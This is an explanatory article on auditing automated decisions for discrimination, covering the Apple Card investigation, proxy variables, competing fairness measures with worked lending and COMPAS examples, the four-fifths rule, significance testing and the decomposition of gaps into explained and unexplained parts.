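# Using explanations and statistical fairness measures to detect and justify discrimination in automated decisions

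## What a fairness audit measures and what an explanation reports

Banks, employers and public agencies use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a benefit payment. These models can produce worse results for one group than for another. Researchers have two sets of tools for examining the models, and people often use one when they need the other. A fairness audit compares a model's decisions, or its mistakes, across groups such as women and men. An explanation describes which inputs influenced a decision and in which direction.

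Suppose a bank refuses a woman's loan application. She wants to know why, and answering her requires her application and access to the model. The bank's regulator wants to know whether the bank refuses women too often. That requires the decisions on thousands of applicants and the sex of each, but little knowledge of how the model works.

A full answer to one question may not answer the other. Suppose the woman learns that the bank refused her because her debts were too high for her income. That explanation may be true whether the bank refuses women and men at the same rate or refuses women twice as often. Likewise, a regulator who finds identical refusal rates has not learned whether refusing this woman was a mistake.

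### The Apple Card investigation

New York's financial regulator faced both questions at once. In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that the credit limit on his new Apple Card was 20 times his wife's. He said that they filed joint tax returns and that a customer service agent could not explain the difference. Others joined in, including a co-founder of Apple.

The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) describes how the department investigated both questions. For the group question, it ran a regression, a statistical method for comparing applicants who are alike in other respects, on data for nearly 400,000 New York applicants. It found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. For the individual question, the department asked Goldman Sachs, the bank behind the card, to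 explain its decision on each person who had complained. The bank could name the factors in every case, such as credit score, income, existing debt and missed payments, and none was unlawful to use.

Those individual answers provide little evidence about whether the lender treated women as a group fairly. Both a fair lender and one whose lawful factors happened to count against women in general would have lawful reasons for each complainant's limit. The regression could not show why any particular wife's limit was low, which required examining both spouses' credit files. The department found that the spouses typically had different credit scores, and that in some couples only one spouse was named on the mortgage. It found no evidence of unlawful discrimination, but faulted the bank for poor customer service and a lack of transparency.

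### Protected attributes and two kinds of discrimination

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or race, on which the law forbids discrimination. The main US statute against discrimination in lending is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which dates from the 1970s and covers sex, marital status, race, nationality, religion, age and the receipt of public assistance. A disparity, or gap, is a measured difference in outcomes or errors between groups that differ in a protected attribute. Calling a difference a disparity does not imply that it is wrong.

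Direct discrimination, called disparate treatment in the US, means treating people worse because of a protected attribute. Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact, means applying a neutral-looking rule that puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. Anderson and Visweswaran (2025) pair the terms this way in *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning*, and add that a model that doesn't use protected attributes as inputs is less prone to disparate treatment but can still cause disparate impact.

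Usage is looser than these definitions suggest. The New York State Department of Financial Services describes disparate impact as a neutral policy that results in unequal outcomes, without mentioning justification. Almost any lender's income test would fit that description. An unequal outcome becomes a wrong when it lacks a justification, and the legal tests for justification differ between countries and statutes.

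Disparate impact is now in dispute in American credit law. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a federal rule in effect since 21 July 2026, amended the provisions on disparate impact. The bureau will no longer use disparate impact under the Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026). Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations sued over the rule in October.

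Lenders would still be unwise to stop comparing outcomes across groups. A legal briefing, Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*, warns that they can be liable for disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act. States also bring their own cases. The Massachusetts Office of the Attorney General's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) describes a settlement with Earnest Operations, which allegedly failed to mitigate the risk that its AI underwriting models would disparately harm non-white and non-citizen consumers.

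### Kinds of explanation

A local explanation describes why a model made its decision about one person, while a global explanation describes how the model behaves over a whole population. Anderson and Visweswaran show both for a model that predicts urinary tract infections in small children. One chart shows how far each feature, such as the child's age or fever, moved a single patient's predicted risk above or below the average. Another ranks the features by the average size of those movements across all patients.

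The refused applicant needs a local explanation. An ordinary global explanation is not enough for the regulator, because it does not compare groups. It averages how much each input moves the score and ignores the direction. An input that raises every man's score and lowers every woman's by the same amount can therefore rank equally with an input that raises and lowers scores regardless of sex.

Explanations also differ in form. *On Explaining Unfairness* (Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues, 2024) sorts the methods into families, three of which matter most here. Feature attribution gives each input a score for its share in the result. For example, it can show how much an applicant's debts counted against her and how much her steady job counted in her favor. SHAP, a popular version, uses Shapley values, which divide a total among the inputs that produced it.

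A counterfactual explanation is a small change to a person's inputs that would have changed the decision, such as 2,000 dollars less debt. Apple and Goldman Sachs launched something similar in June 2020. Their "Path to Apple Card" programme gives declined applicants step-by-step instructions, such as paying on time and reducing card debt. Applicants who complete them are approved. More than 70,000 people had enrolled by March 2021. The instructions are useful to the applicant, but a regulator could not tell from one applicant's instructions whether women on average have to change more than men to be approved.

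A surrogate model is a simple model, such as a linear formula or a short list of rules, that an analyst fits to imitate a complicated one. It may imitate the original model for the whole population or only for applicants similar to a particular one. Its value depends on its fidelity, meaning how closely it matches what the original model does, because a surrogate with low fidelity doesn't explain the original model.

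### Why deleting the protected attribute does not remove the gap

Deleting the protected attribute from the data, which computer scientists call fairness through unawareness, fails to prevent discrimination because of proxies. A proxy is an input that carries information about a protected attribute the model does not receive. *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual example, the postcode. Where people of different races live in different districts, an address is a fairly good guide to race.

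For example, suppose a lender considers only which district applicants live in, and approves 70% of those from the northern district and 40% of those from the southern one. Its data doesn't include race. Of 1,000 white applicants, 800 live in the north, compared with 200 of 1,000 Black applicants.

| | North | South | Both districts |
|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants approved | 560 of 800 (70%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 640 of 1,000 (64%) |
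| Black applicants approved | 140 of 200 (70%) | 320 of 800 (40%) | 460 of 1,000 (46%) |

Within each district the lender approves both groups at the same rate, but their overall approval rates differ by 18 percentage points. If an auditor changed the race on a Black applicant's file to white, the decision would stay the same, because the lender's rule does not use race. A feature attribution would correctly give race a score of zero.

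Deleting the postcode as well would close the gap in this toy case, but it would leave the lender with nothing to decide on. Real lenders hold many inputs, and several of them together may still identify the group without the postcode. Inputs other than addresses can also be proxies. Fragkathoulas and colleagues mention résumé keywords as a proxy for gender and personality tests as a proxy for disability.

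Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions Made by AI*, prove a stronger result. They define a proxy strictly, as an input that in some context lets one deduce the protected attribute with certainty. Wherever such a proxy exists, one can write two models that give the same decision to every real applicant, even though only one of them relies on the protected attribute.

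The example comes from a German credit dataset. A model rates a man called Yahya a good risk. His explanation is a minimal set of facts that guarantees the same decision for anyone who shares them, and it covers his age, his savings, the duration of his last credit, the purpose of the loan (a car) and his being single. It does not include his sex. But the dataset contains no single women who wanted credit for a car, so among the people in it the explanation can only apply to men. This pattern is fragile, since the first single woman to apply for a car loan would break it. Still, an explanation can leave out sex and apply only to men, and Yahya could not tell this from the explanation alone.

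So a reassuring explanation is weak evidence about groups. Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, conclude that low importance for a protected attribute is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to meet the standard measures of group fairness. The postcode lender shows why it is not sufficient. As for necessity, one way for that lender to approve both groups at equal rates would be to set a lower bar for Black applicants. Race would then show up as important in the explanations, and the gap would be gone. (Whether the law would allow it is another matter.)

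### The gap, its cause and its acceptability

The claims that a gap exists, that it arises in a certain way, and that it is acceptable each need their own evidence, but arguments about discrimination by models tend to treat them as a single claim.

An auditor can establish that a gap exists by counting decisions and ruling out chance. Deck and colleagues, who reviewed 175 articles on explanations and fairness, point out that the distribution of a model's decisions can show whether it meets a formal fairness criterion, without any explanation method. For the postcode lender, the gap is 18 points. Showing how the gap arises requires more than the overall count. The rates are equal within each district, so the whole difference arises through the postcode.

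Neither finding shows whether the gap is acceptable, and further calculations from the table will not show it either. The lender may argue that southern applicants default more often. A critic may answer that a bank should judge people by their own payment record, not their neighbours'.

It is easy to assume that explaining a difference also justifies it, as Mehrabi and colleagues do in their entry on what they call explainable discrimination. They take a widely used income dataset in which men earn more than women on average, attribute the difference to women's shorter working hours, and conclude that such a difference is acceptable and legal because other attributes can explain it. This conclusion holds only if working hours are a proper ground for the difference in pay. They often are, but if an employer offers overtime mainly to men, hours explain the pay gap just as well without justifying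 it.

In the Apple Card investigation, the department published no approval rates or average limits by sex, so an outsider cannot tell how large the gap was before the department compared applicants with equivalent credit characteristics. The department also raised a concern about lawful factors such as credit history, noting that payday lenders typically do not report loans that borrowers repay, while unpaid ones frequently appear in credit reports. Such loans can therefore damage but hardly improve the records of borrowers with little access to mainstream banks, who tend to belong to communities of colour. A lender may lawfully use the resulting credit history even though it still reflects the effects of past discrimination.

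A statistical gap between groups is therefore a poor basis, on its own, for alleging discrimination. Ferrara (2026) argues in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that such a gap cannot distinguish unjustifiable bias from the influence of legitimate features. Ferrara also argues that a gap of zero does not rule out bias, because a model can favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, with the two effects cancelling out.

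### The order of work

An auditor of the postcode lender would first measure the 18-point gap and test whether it could be due to chance. She would then work out how much of the gap legitimate factors account for. The answer is all of it if she counts the postcode as a legitimate factor, and none of it if she doesn't. She therefore has to make part of the judgement about justification before this calculation, and she should record it then rather than leave it implicit in her choice of variables.

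Next she traces the remaining gap to particular inputs, to single decisions and to the causal routes by which group membership affects the outcome. She checks that the explanations she has relied on match what the model does, particularly if the lender supplied them, since the lender has an interest in which explanation she reads. She can decide whether the gap is justified only after these steps, because a justification based on a false account of the cause is worthless. In the last step, disclosure, the regulator gets the group figures and the evidence behind them, and the refused applicant gets the reasons for her own refusal.

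## Measuring a disparity and testing whether it is real

The same lender can look fair on one measure of disparity and unfair on another. To see how, take a new invented lender, unrelated to the one that went by postcode. It receives 1,000 applications from group A and 1,000 from group B. Assume for now that the auditor knows who would repay a loan, including the people the lender turned away. (No real auditor knows this, and the assumption has to go later on.)

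| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 560 | 390 |
| Approved, would default | 40 | 30 |
| Refused, would repay | 140 | 210 |
| Refused, would default | 260 | 370 |
| All applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |

So 700 people in group A and 600 in group B would repay, and the lender approves 600 and 420.

### Three measures and what they take for granted

The simplest measure compares selection rates, the share of each group that the lender approves. In the formulas below, P means the share of people and the vertical bar means "among".

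Difference: P(approved | A) − P(approved | B) = 60% − 42% = 18 points

Ratio: P(approved | B) ÷ P(approved | A) = 42% ÷ 60% = 0.70

Demographic parity requires a difference of zero, or a ratio of 1. Using it as the standard assumes that a difference in repayment between the groups does not justify approving them at different rates. Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026), in *Shapley meets Rawls*, note that groups with different levels of merit can then receive the same expected outcome, which people may see as unfair. Demographic parity also does not restrict which applicants the lender approves within each group. This lender could reach it by approving 180 more people drawn by lot from the refused applicants in group B, about 115 of whom would default.

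Equalised odds brings in the real outcome. It requires equal approval rates among people who would repay (the true positive rate) and among people who would default (the false positive rate):

P(approved | would repay, A) = P(approved | would repay, B)

P(approved | would default, A) = P(approved | would default, B)

The lender approves 560 of 700 creditworthy applicants in group A, a true positive rate of 80%, and 390 of 600 in group B, or 65%. Among applicants who are not creditworthy, it approves 40 of 300 in group A, a false positive rate of 13.3%, and 30 of 400 in group B, or 7.5%. The lender fails both comparisons because group B has the lower approval rate in each. A creditworthy applicant has a 35% chance of refusal in group B, compared with 20% in group A.

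Equalised odds treats the recorded outcome as the truth about a person, which it may not be. If the lender charges group B higher interest, some borrowers in that group will default because of the higher rate, and the records will show them as bad risks.

Sufficiency turns the question round and starts from the decision. Approval should imply the same chance of repayment in both groups, and so should refusal:

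P(would repay | approved, A) = P(would repay | approved, B)

P(would repay | refused, A) = P(would repay | refused, B)

The lender nearly satisfies sufficiency. Of the people it approves, 93.3% repay in group A and 92.9% in group B. Of those it refuses, 35.0% in group A and 36.2% in group B would have repaid. Like equalised odds, sufficiency relies on the recorded outcome. A lender can also satisfy it while treating good applicants in the two groups quite differently. This lender refuses 210 of the 600 good applicants in group B and 140 of the 700 in group A.

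### Why the measures conflict

The lender could cite the sufficiency figures in its defence, a critic could cite the true positive rates, and neither would be mistaken. The two measures conflict because the groups have different base rates, meaning the share of each group that would repay (70% and 60%).

Approved and refused applicants together make up the whole group, so

base rate = selection rate × repayment among the approved + refusal rate × repayment among the refused

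For group A this gives 0.60 × 0.933 + 0.40 × 0.35 = 0.70. If a lender met both demographic parity and sufficiency, the numbers on the right-hand side would be the same for both groups, so their base rates would be equal. The base rates differ, so no lender facing these applicants can meet both criteria.

Equalised odds and sufficiency conflict for a similar reason. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an equation that ties the error rates to the base rate. Write p for the base rate and PPV (positive predictive value) for the share of approved applicants who repay. Then

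false positive rate = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × true positive rate

The true positive rate times p gives the approved repayers as a share of the group. Multiplying by (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV, the number of defaulters per repayer among the approved, gives the approved defaulters as a share of the group. Dividing by 1 − p converts this to a share of all defaulters. For group A, (0.7 ÷ 0.3) × (40 ÷ 560) × 0.80 is 13.3%, and for group B, (0.6 ÷ 0.4) × (30 ÷ 390) × 0.65 is 7.5%. Both match the rates calculated from the counts.

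Suppose the lender gets better data on group B and raises its true positive rate to 80%, with the same repayment among the approved as in group A. The first factor is still 1.5 for group B and 2.33 for group A, so the false positive rates would be 8.6% and 13.3%. If the lender instead gives group B exactly the error rates of group A, sufficiency fails:

| | Group A | Group B now | Group B with A's error rates |
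|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 60% | 42% | 53% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 65% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 13.3% | 7.5% | 13.3% |
| Repayment among the approved | 93.3% | 92.9% | 90.0% |
| Repayment among the refused | 35.0% | 36.2% | 25.7% |

The selection rates still differ by about 7 points in the last column. Even a lender that could foresee every default would approve 70% of group A and 60% of group B.

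### The COMPAS dispute and the impossibility result

The best-known real case involves COMPAS, a tool from Northpointe that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. Here the "positive" decision is a high-risk rating, so a false positive harms the defendant, whereas a false positive in lending gets the applicant a loan.

Journalists at ProPublica checked defendants' risk ratings for equalised odds. They reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating. Among those who did reoffend, Black defendants were about half as likely to have a low-risk rating. Northpointe answered that high-risk defendants of both races reoffended at about the same rate, which is half of what sufficiency requires.

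Chouldechova reanalyzed the data on 6,150 Black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida. Within two years, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended. Under her equation, with those base rates, a tool that had equal predictive value for both groups and identified the same share of reoffenders in each would still have a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. Some critics thought ProPublica had set the cutoff for "high risk" too low, but the imbalance persisted at the higher cutoff they preferred.

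The imbalance can do harm even though it follows from arithmetic. Chouldechova shows that if a high-risk rating brings a longer sentence, people who would not have reoffended get more extra time, on average, in the group with the higher false positive rate. The gap equals the length added times the difference in false positive rates, so with 12 months added and a difference of 20 percentage points, it is 2.4 months. The base rates are also open to question because reoffending is generally measured by arrests. If the police watch one group more closely, its measured base rate rises even if its members behave no differently.

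Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove the general result for scores that estimate a probability. They set three conditions:

- Among people with a given score, the share who have the real outcome should equal the score, in each group separately.
- People who have the outcome should receive the same average score in both groups.
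- So should people who do not have it.

A scoring method can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or if it predicts every case perfectly. Requiring only approximate fairness helps little, since a method that nearly meets the conditions still needs nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The theorem applies to human judges as well as software because it does not depend on how anyone arrives at the scores.

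Equal base rates make it possible to meet the conditions but do not guarantee it, because a careless lender can still treat two identical populations quite differently. The version for yes-or-no decisions also has a small gap. Suppose a cautious lender approved only people who were certain to repay, and approved half of each group's repayers. It would have equal error rates and 100% repayment among the approved, whatever the base rates. If the base rates differed, sufficiency would fail only among the people it refused.

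The measures can't all be satisfied at once, so someone has to choose among them, and Amri-Jouidel and colleagues call that choice a matter of ethical values. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell warn in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020) that would-be discriminators could pick whichever measure suits them best. An auditor should therefore name the main measure before seeing the results and publish the underlying counts so that others can calculate the remaining measures.

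### The four-fifths rule

American employment law has had a numerical benchmark since 1978. Guidelines from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for job discrimination, and other agencies treat a selection ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, write the rule as a formula that can be applied to any yes-or-no decision:

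P(approved | B) ÷ P(approved | A) ≤ 0.8

The invented lender, at 0.70, falls well short. It could pass by approving 60 more people from group B or by refusing 75 more from group A, though the refusals would help nobody.

The four-fifths rule ignores sample size. If an employer hires 6 of 10 men and 4 of 10 women, the ratio is 0.67, which fails, though changing two decisions would have closed the gap. A lender that approves 60% of one group of 1,000 and 49% of another passes with a ratio of 0.82, though chance alone would very rarely produce a gap that large. The result can also depend on whether one compares approvals or refusals. Approval rates of 99% and 96% pass easily with a ratio of 0.97, but the second group is refused at four times the rate of the first.

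The ratio also does not determine whether a disparity is unlawful. Feldman and colleagues note that the US Supreme Court has resisted a "rigid mathematical formula" and that an employer can defend a disparate impact by showing business necessity.

They also prove that a model can break the rule only if its inputs could be used to guess each person's group better than chance. They measure this by averaging the error rates in the two groups, which gives 50% for pure guessing. For a violation to be possible, some way of guessing from the inputs must have an average error no higher than 50% minus one-eighth of the disadvantaged group's selection rate, or about 45% for this lender. Guessing "A" for everyone approved and "B" for everyone refused would be wrong for 40% of group A and 42% of group B, an average of 41%, so the decisions alone reveal something about group membership. An auditor without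 access to the model can use this result to test the inputs as a whole. The test reveals little when the lender approves hardly anyone from the disadvantaged group, because the threshold is then close to 50%.

The rule's official standing is in doubt because the EEOC plans to rescind its part of the guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* describes the proposal going to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the agency's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. The EEOC wrote that rescinding its part would not affect how other agencies interpret and apply the guidelines. Fairness software will presumably keep 0.8 as a default because it is convenient.

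### Could chance have produced the gap?

An auditor who has every one of the lender's decisions still needs statistics. The gap in those decisions is 18 points, but she wants to know about the lender's way of deciding, which it will also apply to next month's applicants. Even a process with no tendency to favour either group will produce some gap in any batch of applications.

The two-proportion test compares the observed gap with the gaps that chance alone would usually produce:

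z = (60% − 42%) ÷ √[ p(1 − p) × (1/n + 1/n) ]

In this formula, p is the approval rate for both groups together (here 51%) and n is the number of applicants in each group. If the process favoured neither group, z would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only 5% of the time. With 1,000 applicants per group, z is about 8, and chance would produce a result that extreme less than once in a trillion times. With 50 applicants per group and the same rates (30 approvals against 21), z is 1.8, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time.

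A result like the second one does not show that the lender is fair, though people often read it that way. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true gaps that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about −1 to 37 points, so a sample of 50 applicants per group is too small to distinguish a fair lender from a very unfair one. With 1,000 per group, the interval runs from about 14 to 22 points.

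The same test works on the other measures. The z-score is 6.1 for the gap in true positive rates and 2.5 for the gap in false positive rates. The z-scores for the two sufficiency gaps are 0.3 and 0.4, so those gaps could easily be noise.

Very large samples have the opposite problem. With 100,000 applicants per group, a gap of less than half a percentage point would be statistically significant, though few people would think it mattered. An auditor should therefore report the size of the gap and its confidence interval along with the test result, and shouldn't rely on either the test or the four-fifths rule alone.

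### Small subgroups and many comparisons

A lender may treat women and men alike on average, and Black and white applicants alike on average, and still treat Black women badly. To check for this, an auditor has to split the data by race and sex together, and the subgroups soon become small. With 50 people in each of the two groups being compared, a gap has to reach about 20 percentage points to be statistically significant.

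Ferrara finds that the usual practice of computing a single figure and comparing it with a fixed threshold flags noise in small subgroups and misses real disparities in large ones. His remedy adapts the test to the size of the group. It uses a standard large-sample test where there is enough data, and otherwise Bayesian inference, which yields a range of plausible gaps with a probability attached. The method also gives the smallest gap that an audit could detect in each subgroup. Below that size, auditors should report "not enough data", and they could usefully publish these limits next to the results.

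Splitting the data also multiplies the number of tests. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and two age bands make 20 subgroups. If the lender is perfectly fair and the auditor runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each test has to reach a z of about 3.0. The lender's 18-point gap would easily meet this threshold, but the difference in false positive rates, with a z of 2.5, would not.

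The correction makes real gaps in small subgroups even harder to detect. One sensible compromise is to name a few subgroups in advance, based on complaints or known history, and to treat gaps found in any others as leads to check on fresh data.

The law may also not recognize a gap in a combined subgroup as discrimination. Wachter and colleagues discuss the *Parris* case, in which a man alleged discrimination based on the combination of his age and sexual orientation. The European Court of Justice held that a rule that does not discriminate on either ground alone cannot discriminate on the two combined. A European auditor might therefore find good evidence of a gap for older gay men and still have trouble turning it into a legal claim.

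### The missing outcomes of refused applicants

A lender learns whether applicants would repay only if it lends to them, so a real auditor would not have all eight counts in the lender's table, as we have assumed so far. The auditor would have the four counts for approved applicants and only the total number of refusals in each group, 400 in group A and 580 in group B.

From these she can calculate selection rates, and the repayment rates of 93.3% and 92.9% among the approved. She cannot calculate the base rates, the true and false positive rates, or the second half of sufficiency. The measures on which this lender looks worst, apart from the selection rate, are therefore the ones she can't see. (Chouldechova was better placed, with two-year outcomes for the defendants in her data.)

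The data limit the true positive rate only to a wide range. For group B, the rate is 100% if none of the 580 refused applicants would have repaid, and 40% (390 of 970) if all of them would have. For group A, the range is 58% to 100%. An auditor who reports a single figure is assuming how many of the refused applicants would have repaid.

Credit analysts usually assume that refused applicants would repay at the same rate as approved applicants with similar files. This assumption is weakest, and matters most, for people unlike anyone the lender has approved. An auditor can sometimes check whether refused applicants repaid other lenders, but those who found a loan elsewhere may be more likely to repay than those who did not.

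The cleanest solution is for the lender to approve a random sample of the people it would otherwise refuse. Suppose it approves 58 of the 580 refused applicants in group B, and 21 repay. The auditor would estimate that 36% of the 580 would have repaid. Allowing for chance, the true positive rate would then lie roughly between 58% and 74%, a far narrower range than 40% to 100%. The other 37 loans would go bad, and losses like these are presumably why lenders seldom volunteer to do this.

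### Whom to compare

All the rates so far are based on an assumed 1,000 applicants per group, but in a real case the parties may dispute who belongs in the comparison. The leading European authority is the European Court of Justice's *Regina v Secretary of State for Employment, ex parte Nicole Seymour-Smith* (1999). Nicole Seymour-Smith and Laura Perez lost their jobs in 1991 after more than a year's work, and could not claim for unfair dismissal because British law required two years with the same employer. They argued that fewer women than men could meet this condition.

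The court held that the best approach is to compare the proportions of men who can and cannot meet the condition with the same proportions for women. Counting the people affected is not enough, because the count depends on how many men and women work. For example, group B makes up 59% of the invented lender's refusals. If only 200 people from group B had applied, with the same approval rate, they would make up 22% of refusals, and the lender would look much better without having changed how it makes decisions.

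In 1985, when the two-year rule came in, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met it. The ratio is 0.89, which would pass the four-fifths rule. But 31.1% of women and 22.6% of men did not meet it, so women were nearly 1.4 times as likely to go without protection. The European court compared the percentages who qualified and thought the figures did not appear to show a "considerably smaller" percentage of women. It added that a smaller gap might be enough if it was persistent and relatively constant over a long period, and left that question to the British courts.

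Wachter and colleagues cite the case as one in which the difference was too small to amount to indirect discrimination. That is a fair reading of the European judgment, but in *Regina v. Secretary of State for Employment, ex parte Seymour Smith* (2000), the House of Lords held by three to two that the difference was considerable. The gap had stayed between 7.1 and 8.8 points every year from 1985 to 1991, and the majority relied on its persistence across the whole national workforce. Lord Nicholls, for the majority, described the figures as "in borderline country". The women still lost, because the majority accepted the government's justification for the rule.

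Both sides had agreed on the statistics, so the judges disagreed about how large a gap must be to matter, which no significance test could have determined. Wachter and colleagues find no fixed threshold in European case law, which instead uses many phrases such as "far more" and "considerably more".

Wachter and colleagues find a rough principle that the pool should match the scope of the rule under challenge. The European court rejected figures on part-time workers in Berlin because the rule at issue applied throughout Germany. A German court accepted figures for Bavaria because the rule covered only civil servants there. The principle is hard to apply online. Wachter and colleagues ask whether the pool for a job advertised by Amazon is the whole world, the people who applied, or only the qualified applicants.

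The choice of whom to count could matter a lot to the lender. Suppose that another 200 people from group B gave up after a pre-check on the website indicated that they were unlikely to succeed. If they are counted as refused, the group's approval rate drops from 42% to 35% and the ratio from 0.70 to 0.58. An auditor who starts from completed applications will miss them. Restricting the pool to people with similar incomes or debts instead produces a conditional measure.

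### When nobody has recorded the group

All of these calculations require knowing who belongs to which group, and often nobody has recorded this. US lenders generally may not ask about race outside mortgage lending. Wachter and colleagues explain that in Europe, data protection law discourages the collection of sensitive data, and figures on ethnic origin, disability and sexual orientation are often unavailable. Official US data on employers may also shrink, because the EEOC (2026) has proposed ending the EEO-1 to EEO-6 reports, in which employers and other bodies give the make-up of their workforce or membership.

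When auditors have to estimate a person's sex, they commonly use first names. For race, the standard American method combines surname and address. Suppose that 40% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group B and the other 60% to group A, and that the applicant's district is home to 3% of all group B members and 1% of all group A members. The weight for B is 0.40 × 0.03 = 0.012, and the weight for A is 0.60 × 0.01 = 0.006. The applicant's chance of belonging to group B is therefore 0.012 / (0.012 + 0.006), or two-thirds. The calculation assumes that, within each group, people with different surnames are spread over the districts in the same way.

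The auditor can assign everyone to their more likely group or use the probabilities as weights. Assignment is easier to follow and shows how errors affect the measured disparity. Suppose she assigns 200 of the 1,000 people in each group to the wrong group, and these errors are unrelated to who gets a loan. Her "group A" then has an approval rate of 56.4%, and her "group B" has a rate of 45.6%. The gap shrinks from 18 percentage points to 10.8, and the ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.81, so a lender that fails the four-fifths rule appears to pass it.

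If she knows the error rates, she can correct the measured gap. The errors multiply the real gap by 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.6, so she divides 10.8 by 0.6 to get 18. But the significance test assumes her labels are correct, so the confidence interval around the corrected gap has to be wider to allow for uncertainty in the error rates.

The correction fails if the mistakes are correlated with the decisions, as they probably are when the auditor guesses group from address. Members of group B who live in mostly group A districts are the most likely to be misclassified, and they may also be richer than the rest of group B. Suppose the lender approves 60% of the 200 people wrongly counted as A and 42% of the 200 wrongly counted as B. The measured gap is then 25.2 points, well above the true 18, and the correction would raise it to 42. To find out whether her errors widen or narrow the gap, the auditor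 has to ask a sample of applicants which group they belong to and compare their answers with her guesses, separately for approved and refused applicants.

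## Separating the part of a gap that legitimate factors account for

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to a university, which admits 41% of the men and 19% of the women. Chance can't plausibly explain this 22-point gap. The university answers that most of the women applied to medicine, which rejects most applicants, while most of the men applied to computer science, which is easier to get into. Even if that is true, it may account for only part of the gap.

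Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, invented this university to show how to divide a gap in two. They published a longer version as Kamiran, Zliobaite and Calders (2013), in *Quantifying explainable discrimination and removing illegal discrimination in automated decision making*. The method needs an explanatory attribute, a factor that differs between the groups and that the law or experts accept as a proper ground for decisions. Here it is the choice of programme. Then

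total gap = explained part + unexplained part

The explained part is the gap that would exist if each programme admitted men and women at the same rate, and the unexplained part is the rest.

### The admissions example

| Programme and sex | Applied | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, women | 800 | 120 | 15% |
| Medicine, men | 200 | 50 | 25% |
| Computer science, women | 200 | 70 | 35% |
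| Computer science, men | 800 | 360 | 45% |

To find the explained part, the auditor has to choose a reference rate for each programme, the single acceptance rate that the programme would have applied to everyone. Žliobaitė and colleagues use the average of the women's and men's rates, which is 20% for medicine and 40% for computer science. At those rates the university would accept 240 women (24%) and 360 men (36%), so applicants' choice of programme explains 12 points of the 22-point gap and leaves 10 unexplained.

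As a formula, with a sum over the programmes:

explained part = Σ (share of men choosing the programme − share of women choosing it) × reference rate

= (0.2 − 0.8) × 20% + (0.8 − 0.2) × 40% = 12 points

The researchers call the other 10 points "bad discrimination", which is more than the arithmetic can show. They assume that men and women within each programme are equally able. At a real university, the men applying to medicine might have better grades, and some of the 10 points would then have a legitimate cause that the table does not record. If the women had better grades, 10 points would understate the discrimination. The unexplained part is also less certain than the whole gap, because it depends on small groups such as the 200 men in medicine. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 15 points.

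The explained part can be negative, and it can then hide a disadvantage from an auditor who looks only at the overall rates. Suppose the two sexes swapped their choices, so that 800 women applied to computer science and 800 men to medicine, and the four acceptance rates stayed the same. The university would accept 31% of women and 29% of men, so women would be 2 points ahead overall while trailing by 10 points in each programme. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

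### Which rate to treat as fair

To justify using the average, Žliobaitė and colleagues assume that an assessor first scores each applicant without bias, then adds a fixed amount to every man's score and subtracts the same amount from every woman's. The fair rate then lies roughly midway between the two observed rates. If the assessor had scored the men correctly and marked down only the women, the men's rates would be the right reference. In the example here, men lead by 10 points in both programmes, so the men's rates, the women's rates and the averages all give the same split of 12 and 10.

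Using pooled acceptance rates as the reference changes the answer. Medicine accepted 170 of its 1,000 applicants, or 17%, and computer science accepted 430, or 43%. The explained part is now 0.6 × (43 − 17) = 15.6 points, and the unexplained part falls to 6.4, even though women trail by 10 points in each programme. Women make up 80% of medicine's applicants, so bias against them lowers medicine's pooled rate and makes the programme look more selective than it is. The calculation then counts some of the bias as the difficulty of getting into medicine.

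Pooled rates may be the better choice when the number of places is fixed. Applying the average rates would mean admitting 200 students to medicine, which may have room for only 170. With a fixed number of places, equal treatment within each programme would still leave a gap of 15.6 points, so ending the bias would narrow the gap by only 6.4 points. Žliobaitė and colleagues accept that a fixed number of places may be the better assumption for scholarships or university admissions, and a fixed standard for loans and salaries. The university's lawyers will presumably prefer the figure of 6.4 points and the applicants' lawyers the figure of 10, so an auditor should report both and state the assumption behind each.

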